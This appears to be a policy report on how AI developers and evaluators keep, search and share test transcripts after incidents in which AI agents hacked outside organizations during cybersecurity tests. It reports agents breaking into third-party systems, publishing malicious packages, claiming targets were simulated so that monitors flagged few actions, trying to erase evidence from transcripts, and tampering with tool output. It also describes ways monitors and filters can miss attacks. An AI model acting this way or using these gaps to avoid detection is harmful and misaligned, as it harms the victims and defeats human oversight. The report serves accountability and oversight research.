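The record of a test run is a transcript and a score, which software usually attaches. In a capture-the-flag test, a common measure of hacking skill, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag) from a practice network, and the score may show only whether it succeeded. For a red-team attack, the score is the attack's success rate.

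A full record also includes a judgment of how severe any dangerous or forbidden behavior was. Software can produce a score without anyone opening the transcript, but a person or an AI model has to read at least part of it to judge severity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, most often publishes average pass rates, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Ududec said in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a talk on AISI's methods, that reports in industry and government cover what agents accomplish but not how.

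A pass rate can omit much of what a model did during a test. In one Anthropic test, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into the company's database. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another package. In a table of results, this run would presumably count as one failed attempt.

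System cards also describe some behavior, but METR took only 21 incidents from Anthropic's cards, while Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts.

The main obstacle to reading transcripts is their length. A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. A person would need about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* that it used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests because people could not feasibly have read every transcript.

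Testers can't get around this by asking the model what it did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their reasoning either. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models, so an outside tester's record may also be less complete than the developer's.

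### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, two days after the disclosure, and covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained access to the systems of three organizations.

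An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company knew this until the July review.

Records of the April incident had been in storage for about three months, but finding it took only about a day. The records were evidently good enough to reveal it, and Anthropic had the tools to search them but no particular reason to look until July. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

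Sampling works badly for events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500. If Anthropic had checked one run in ten at random, it would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and about a 0.3 percent chance of including at least one from each incident. The software would also have had to flag the sampled runs as incidents.

Anthropic also could not count on the victims to report the activity. The two organizations it managed to reach before publishing its findings had not detected it. Hugging Face did notice its own intruder, but a developer that waits for victims' reports will miss break-ins that victims don't notice.

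### The set that the first search missed

Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review the incidents, with access to all the transcripts. While assembling these in August, staff found a set that the July search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the July review relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Presumably, an AI agent decided where to look. The user of such a search may not know which files the agent never opened.

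Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to prepare a full set of records for somebody else. If METR had asked only for the transcripts of the three known incidents, the transcript of the fourth, from January, might still be unread. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of every run before asking for any particular transcript, and compare that list with an independent count, such as the job scheduler's record of runs started.

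Anthropic then greatly widened its search to include all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with reinforcement learning environments, the logs of agents that worked for other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Method | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 | Agentic search | Three, the earliest from April |
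| August 2026 | The set missed in July | Scan of that set | One, from January |
| After the August discovery | About 481 million | Automatic filter, then review by Claude | The same four, and no others of similar or worse severity |

### What the two-stage scan could miss

In the first stage of the widest search, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 percent of the total. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

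Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the guide to an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts, describes pattern-based scanners and scanners that use a language model. A pattern-based scanner searches for particular kinds of text. It needs so little computing that it can run on hundreds of millions of files, but it cannot interpret the text. Anthropic's filter, for example, could pick out transcripts containing a web address, but Claude then had to determine whether the model had only read a page or had attacked the site.

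The filter could miss an attack if the stored transcript left out part of a tool's output, or if the model's code assembled an address that never appeared in full. It might also miss a model that attacked the developer's own internal systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because internal computers often have no public address. Claude did not review the about 472 million transcripts that the filter set aside before the second stage. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence about break-ins over the internet but much weaker evidence about other misconduct.

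Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would help, but it could still miss many problems. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained a problem. Among 472 million transcripts, up to 472,000 could still contain one.

The analysis agent in the second stage may be misled by what the model under review wrote about its own actions. Anthropic found this weakness in a separate tool, an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the software package incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of them.

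Always removing the reasoning would cause the opposite problem. The same monitor caught another of the incidents, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. An inspector could have an analysis agent read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send a person any transcript flagged on either reading.

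The wider scan found all four known incidents again, including the one that had gotten past the monitor. This is encouraging, but the test is weak, because a scan that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about 20 percent of the time. Staff also knew about these incidents when they ran the scan. Inspect Scout lets users check a scanner against human-labeled examples. A harder test would be to hide staged incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the scan, and count how many it finds.

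People could not have done the second stage. At ten minutes each, reading 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 770 working years. Staff could read whatever Claude escalated, but for the rest Anthropic had to trust its own model's judgment. The conclusion that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder ones.

### A government body with its own transcripts

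AISI holds the transcripts of the tests it runs, so it does not have to ask a developer for them. In late July it tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs altogether. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond the limits of the test and affected the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

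In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off to measure what the models could do.

AISI's first clue came from network traffic, not a transcript. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the behavior had been going on, in one run or another, since July 25. *Incident Report*, a blog post by Willison (2026), reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of the worst run.

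Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, because AISI had earlier analyzed 6,390 of its own transcripts and found problems such as models refusing tasks and tools failing. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* urged other evaluators to review theirs. On July 21, a week before the alert, AISI stated that it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. That review is meant to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results, so it can still serve its purpose days or weeks after a run.

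The same July 21 post described an earlier near miss. AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. A security alert also drew attention to that case. AISI strengthened its defenses but still allowed open internet access in the tests that began four days after the post. It has since acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

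Reading even a few transcripts would probably have revealed the problem at AISI. A random sample of five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have had a 71 percent chance of including at least one of the nine. The set was also small enough for AISI to review every run, which it did over the following hours and days using both software and experts. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

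Some critics of Anthropic want a public inspector with legal power to obtain records. AISI already had its records and people who could analyze them, but it learned of the attack from network traffic. A law that gave an inspector access to transcripts would probably also need to specify who must review them, how soon after a run, and what share of them they must read.

OpenAI learned of its models' part in these events from the testers. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI notified the company on August 3. Irregular had contacted OpenAI on July 29 about a separate case, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website after another misconfigured test. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own incidents two days before that, so Anthropic's search may have led to the discovery of OpenAI's incident. An inspector who looked only at OpenAI's files might not have found either case, since a tester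 can hold records that the developer lacks. METR also scanned its own evaluations and reports no evidence so far that agents hacked third parties in them (METR, 2026).

### Live monitoring

Anthropic now has software that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that this kind of monitor reliably catches the behavior seen in its past incidents. It has asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously. AISI is also introducing live monitoring.

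Live monitoring prevents harm better than a search months later, because a working monitor could have stopped the January attack while it was happening. If developers use live monitoring everywhere, an inspector will have less need to search old transcripts for break-ins of this kind.

It is less clear how well live monitors will handle behavior that nobody expected. Anthropic built its new monitor after seeing these incidents, which its pre-release testing had not anticipated. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product may be a fairer guide, because it is older and nobody designed it with these incidents in mind. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of those by an unreleased research model, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise.

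A live monitor also has to let legitimate work continue. The filters that stop Anthropic's customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents found in July. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much, including more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript of those incidents. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a later search, since flagging a harmless transcript uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt a test.

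Models may also persuade a monitor not to raise an alarm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated versions of AISI's test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says nothing around it is real.

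Stored transcripts also help people interpret incidents. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of why its models had attacked real systems after closer study of the same records.

An inspector would also need later searches to judge the live monitors. Suppose a developer's monitor blocks 40 escape attempts in a month. The inspector can read those 40 transcripts and see whether the staff responded properly, which OpenAI's staff did not do on June 27. To find out how many attempts the monitor missed, someone has to search the runs that never triggered an alert.

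## How long do the records last?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched transcripts that were several months old, so some of these records last long enough for an outsider to read them. But no law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a developer to keep all of its transcripts, or any of its checkpoints. Evidence about a single event can also disappear piece by piece, because a company stores transcripts, server records and checkpoints separately, and some facts exist only in its engineers' memories.

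### Transcripts with pieces missing

In August 2026 Anthropic could still search transcripts from January. It reports that it also examined training data going back to the Claude 4 series, first released in May 2025, to look for the origin of its models' behavior. These searches don't show how much the company had already deleted, because even the widest one covered only the 481 million transcripts it still had. Anthropic has not published the number of runs that produced them.

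Most of the transcripts that METR and Redwood received from OpenAI were missing small pieces. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files. Sometimes a container reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. Some other transcripts seemed to stop early.

Messages on the agents' board survived these resets, so Wijk and colleagues could use them to estimate the loss. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is five or six percentage points.

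Less than a tenth was lost, but the missing pieces may be concentrated in the hours around the start of the break-in. The resets came in waves, and the two largest were late on July 10 and early on July 11. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. Some agents also tried to cause resets deliberately to remove evidence from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, although a successful attempt would have erased some of its own traces.

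### Exact times

OpenAI's transcripts came with an approximate start and end time for each run, but no timestamps for the actions in between. The company told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them.

OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could check their estimates, and its published timeline gives the minute for more than 30 events. Those times probably came from server and network records, which someone would have had to match with the transcripts one action at a time. If a company deletes its server records after a few months, nobody can do this matching later, even if every transcript survives.

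A run can last for days, so an inspector who knows only when it started and ended cannot easily tell whether an agent was still attacking another company after staff received an alert.

### Server records and wiped machines

On July 5, OpenAI's responders wisely saved the package server's storage before rebuilding the server. OpenAI's timeline attributes both the first file that agents left there, on April 20, and the first message-board post, on May 12, to the old server. Without its storage, the company might not have been able to date either event.

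After the alert on July 19, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began to rebuild the whole cluster, including a database and the storage systems. OpenAI does not mention copying the machines' disks before wiping them. It may well have done so, since security investigators routinely do, but an inspector should ask.

OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, the same day its responders disabled 311 of the server's repositories that agents had used for messages. By then the agents had held administrator rights and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

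Responders can't safely leave evidence where they find it, because other agents may use it. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The safe course is to copy such material somewhere agents cannot reach and then remove the original, as OpenAI did with the files that agents had stored on another company's service, including the Hugging Face credentials.

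### Checkpoints nobody can run

Investigators may be unable to use a checkpoint even if it survives. OpenAI stopped all training and use of HPIM on July 25. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. METR and Redwood arrived four days later and could not run the model.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful with a model whose agents had just broken into another company. But the checkpoints still exist, as far as is publicly known, and OpenAI says it may return models to restricted use for particular purposes. An investigator could therefore ask to run HPIM on isolated machines.

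Anthropic kept its models available, so it was able to resample all three of those involved in the incidents it found in July. Resampling showed that Mythos 5 mostly carried on with its attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, which Anthropic could not have learned from the transcript alone.

### Messages and memories

Very little is known about how long developers keep staff messages. After the Hugging Face incident, several states asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, which may protect messages about that event. An employee's two-line note about an agent behaving strangely has no such protection if nobody has connected it with an incident. Many companies set their chat software to delete old messages automatically, and a developer that does this would lose the note.

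Interviews can fill some of the gaps while memories are fresh. Several OpenAI researchers recalled in interviews with METR and Redwood that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Those interviews took place within weeks of the break-in, while the researchers still worked at the company. A year later, some of them might have left, and former employees may be hard to find or unwilling to talk. Interviews also can't recover a fact that nobody ever knew, such as the number of automatic restarts in Meta's OPT-175B run.

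Outside investigators can lose evidence too, because their access to records may end with their visit. Wijk and colleagues found many similar examples of agents reasoning about one of their experiments, but failed to collect them before leaving OpenAI's offices and could no longer look them up when writing their report.

### What it costs to keep everything

A developer would have an innocent reason to delete records that were expensive to store. Large cloud companies usually charge close to $20 per terabyte per month. At $20, if an average transcript takes up 200 kilobytes, 481 million transcripts would fill about 96 terabytes and cost about $23,000 a year to store.

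A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so all those transcripts would need as much space as 48 checkpoints. Developers save many more than that. OPEN-1B has about 810, one for every 100 steps.

A checkpoint that can be used to resume training is even larger. Common training software also stores a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide the next training step, which brings the total to about 14 bytes per parameter.

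| Records | Size in terabytes | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts at 200 kilobytes | 96 | $23,000 |
| The same number at 20 megabytes | 9,620 | $2.3 million |
| One trillion-parameter checkpoint, parameters only | 2 | $480 |
| 810 checkpoints, parameters only | 1,620 | $390,000 |
| 810 checkpoints from which training can resume | 11,340 | $2.7 million |

The cost depends heavily on the assumed size of a transcript. At about four bytes per token, 200 kilobytes is only 50,000 tokens, while the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident often ran to many millions. The second row shows the cost if every transcript had 5 million tokens. The true average is probably much lower, because Anthropic's collection included many ordinary tests and training tasks.

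Even the higher figure is small for a company that trains models of this size. Reading transcripts costs far more than storing them. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, to analyze roughly 1,300 transcripts. The same amount would pay for about 17 years of storage for all 481 million transcripts at the lower estimate.

Developers have more reason to delete checkpoints, because storing 810 full checkpoints from each of 50 training runs would cost more than $130 million a year. But an inspector doesn't need all of them. Keeping only the parameters from every tenth checkpoint would cost about $39,000 a year per run. An inspector could still run the model as it was at intervals of 1,000 steps and narrow down when a behavior began.

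Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete transcripts, and an even weaker one to delete fault notes or staff messages, which take up almost no space. Developers may have better reasons, such as security and privacy. The July transcripts contain stolen credentials and probably other people's private data, and anyone who obtained them could learn how the attack worked. Old records can also hurt a company in court. A rule that set a minimum retention period would have to say how developers should protect the records they keep.

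### The European Union

The EU sets the longest periods. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act.

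Signatories to the Code of Practice must keep documentation about a model for ten years after it goes on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. This covers the training process, the data and the computing power used. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years and serious incident reports for at least five.

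Red-team findings get the most protection. The Act's Annex XI calls for developers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluations, the results, and any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* places this documentation under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. But a developer can describe a test and its results without keeping all the transcripts.

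The other three types of record are less likely to last. A description of the training process can leave out the notes an engineer wrote during the night. A developer would have to keep signs of reward hacking if it included them in its risk records, and an employee's report if the event turned out to be a serious incident. In both cases, the developer first decides how important the record is.

The ten-year period for model documentation starts when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release HPIM, so it is unclear when the period would begin for HPIM and models like it.

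The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains only one retention rule. A developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from the safety documents it publishes, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

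In practice this rule protects little. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a red-team finding might appear in one. If the developer blacked out a paragraph about it, the law would require the developer to keep that paragraph but not the transcripts behind it. The rule also covers only published documents, so it does not apply to the confidential summaries about internal use that developers send to the state.

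SB 53 does not require developers to keep the evidence behind an incident report. A developer could file a short description of an incident and later delete the logs without breaking this law. A bank, by contrast, must keep the supporting documents for a suspicious activity report.

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same five-year rule for redacted information as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

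The original RAISE Act went further. It required developers to maintain detailed testing records and to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was in use plus five years, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. It also called for an annual independent audit and required developers to keep a summary of it for the same period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment replaced all of these requirements. The rule on testing records would have been the closest either state came to requiring developers to keep red-team findings.

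New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline could help save evidence, since the state would learn of an incident while most of the records still existed. But the Act does not expressly let the state order a developer to preserve them. The new oversight office can make rules to implement the Act, but it is unclear whether those rules could require developers to keep records longer.

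| AI record | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run fault notes | A description of the training process, for 10 years after release; not the notes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Signs of reward hacking | 10 years, if part of the risk records | Only text redacted from a published document, for 5 years | Same as California |
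| Internal behavior reports | 5 years for reports on serious incidents; 10 years if part of the risk records | Only text redacted from a published document, for 5 years | Same as California |
| Red-team findings | Descriptions and results of tests, for 10 years; not all transcripts | Only text redacted from a published summary, for 5 years | Same as California |

### What developers have promised

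The law mostly leaves developers to decide how long to keep transcripts, so their own policies matter more. No major developer appears to have published how long it keeps internal transcripts. The table of contents of Anthropic's main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no heading on records or retention.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how its safeguards "could be improved by updating our data retention policies". The announcement included no new retention periods, and the report may have been about customers' conversations rather than the company's own tests.

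Anthropic has been more definite about models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company, for as long as the company exists. An outsider could hold Anthropic to this promise, which would cover Mythos 5 but not every checkpoint saved during training. The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, so METR can rerun that model only if Anthropic kept the copy.

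## Who owns the records and decides who sees them?

A developer owns nearly all the records of its models, and outsiders have mostly read them on terms the developer agreed to. Other companies, including those the models attacked, hold some of the evidence about an incident. Governments can demand some records by law, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

### Holding, owning, reading and publishing

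Someone can hold a record without owning it, and can have the right to read it without the right to publish it. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI owned the transcripts and kept them on its own systems. The investigators could read about 1,300 of them while working at OpenAI's offices, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything not already public.

It is not entirely clear what owning a transcript means. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so OpenAI may have no copyright in reasoning that a model wrote. The company can still control the text by keeping the files private, binding visitors by contract and treating the contents as trade secrets. It loses most of that control once a transcript becomes public, which helps explain why developers are careful about publication.

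An inspector mainly needs the right to read the records. Unless the inspector can also publish them, everyone else has to take the inspector's conclusions on trust.

### Who holds what after an incident

The developer has the transcripts, the checkpoints and its staff's messages. An outside testing company may have the settings and network logs of the test environment. One such company, Irregular, supplied the environment involved in the incidents that Anthropic found in July, and Anthropic says Irregular is running its own investigation. If Irregular kept logs, they could show when the internet connection opened and which runs used it.

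Irregular may also be able to compare incidents across developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. An inspector at Anthropic would see only Anthropic's cases. Irregular's contracts probably stop it from showing one client's results to another.

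Software and cloud suppliers may have fewer records than an investigator would want. OpenAI's package server used a product called Artifactory, but OpenAI ran the server itself, so the logs are OpenAI's. The agents also got into a computing environment at Modal, a cloud company. Wijk and colleagues explain that one of Modal's customers had rented the environment, and that the agents entered it without compromising Modal's own infrastructure. An investigator would need to ask both companies, because Modal might have records of connections and billing, and the customer would own whatever ran there.

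The victim's logs can provide a check on the developer, because neither the developer nor its models wrote them. Such a check is useful because about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained some false entries, where agents had tampered with the tools whose output the transcripts recorded. OpenAI told the investigators that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders that day, and the transcripts are consistent with that date. An inspector could also use Hugging Face's account records to check OpenAI's statement that it has not seen any agent succeed in creating an account there.

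Some victims can't help in this way. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and a small company might delete its logs before anyone contacts it. A victim also can't see the model's reasoning.

| Holder | Records it has or may have | What they could help confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, checkpoints, training data, staff messages | What the model did and what staff knew |
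| Testing company | Environment settings, network logs | Whether the test was properly isolated |
| Cloud company and its customer | Connection and billing records; files on the rented machine | What the agents ran outside the developer's systems |
| PyPI, the public site for Python software | Uploads, downloads, account registrations | How long Mythos 5's malicious package was available |
| Victim | Server, account and security logs | When the attack began and ended, and what it reached |

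### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said it had chosen June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. The period left out the message boards that agents had used in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

They also weakened a finding about the agreed period. The investigators had no transcripts of agents attacking OpenAI's systems in the week before the company copied the message board, so they could not check whether those agents had edited old messages.

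The investigators also could not search OpenAI's data systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff supplied it. The first set contained only about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

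Indirect access worked fairly well here because OpenAI was willing to look again. It might not have worked with a developer that answered each request literally and volunteered nothing.

OpenAI also controlled the computing the investigators needed. They used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but the model's filters against hacking interfered until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take nearly three hours at the lower limit and about 16 minutes at the higher one.

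The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some background on how it had trained and used HPIM. It gave intellectual property as the reason.

Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. That statement is useful because they had seen the redacted material and wrote the statement themselves. But a cap on the number of excerpts is a crude way to protect trade secrets. A competitor could not train a model on a hundred short passages, although a few of them might have revealed details of OpenAI's training. OpenAI could have removed those details and allowed the rest.

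### Wider access at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under several different arrangements. For a review of part of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and the update, each with an appendix on the differences between them. The documents METR received could help it judge Anthropic's argument, but someone investigating an incident would also need the transcripts behind that argument.

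The agreement Anthropic announced in September, for METR to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models, provides much more. It runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing letting METR run the models involved.

Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can look for causes that nobody suspected when the agreement began. That would have been difficult under OpenAI's seven questions and fixed dates.

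The October arrangement gives six METR employees continuing access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

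Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, but it would have difficulty replacing the computing and equipment they provide.

Anthropic has a plausible commercial reason to redact details of its training, but that reason applies less to incident records. A competitor would learn little about building better models from a record of an ignored alert or a transcript of an agent breaking into a website, unless the record also described how the model was trained.

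If Anthropic redacts the evidence for a finding, a second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing that evidence. The public would still have to take the finding on trust, but two groups that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

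| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly to help OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
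| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; access to a handful of models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access.

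Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. That list would help outsiders judge OpenAI's cooperation, which a report of findings alone would not.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results for such models. If METR and Redwood had worked under this rule, they could have published very little about HPIM, which ran about 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same organization, so it is a poor substitute for an outside reader.

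Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from interviewing employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under this rule, METR and Redwood would have needed OpenAI's confirmation, or other evidence, to publish what its researchers told them about message boards in May.

Requiring a second source is sensible when an employee may be repeating a rumor, but the company may be the only possible second source. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

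A delay in publishing may be harmless or serious, depending on the finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies this time so that attackers can't use a flaw before the company repairs it. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that staff ignored an alert, because an attacker couldn't use it.

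### The case for the developer's control

Developers can give good reasons for limiting what outsiders see. A competitor could use large amounts of raw reasoning to train its own model, and a transcript of a successful attack could help someone repeat it.

Incident records can also contain other people's information. In Anthropic's most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic now holds records of what the model found, but the attacked company never agreed to let anyone else read them. Anthropic has published one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, and said in July that it could not yet release more without risking harm to the affected organizations. Wijk and colleagues left out some of OpenAI's search terms because the terms named outside services that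 nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

These are mostly arguments against publication. An evaluator bound by confidentiality can read a transcript without giving it to a competitor, and staff can black out stolen personal data first. Anthropic invited METR in, partly because it could not publish everything, so it accepts this reasoning. Developers have a stronger case against letting evaluators read the files if the evaluators might lose them.

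### METR's security lapses

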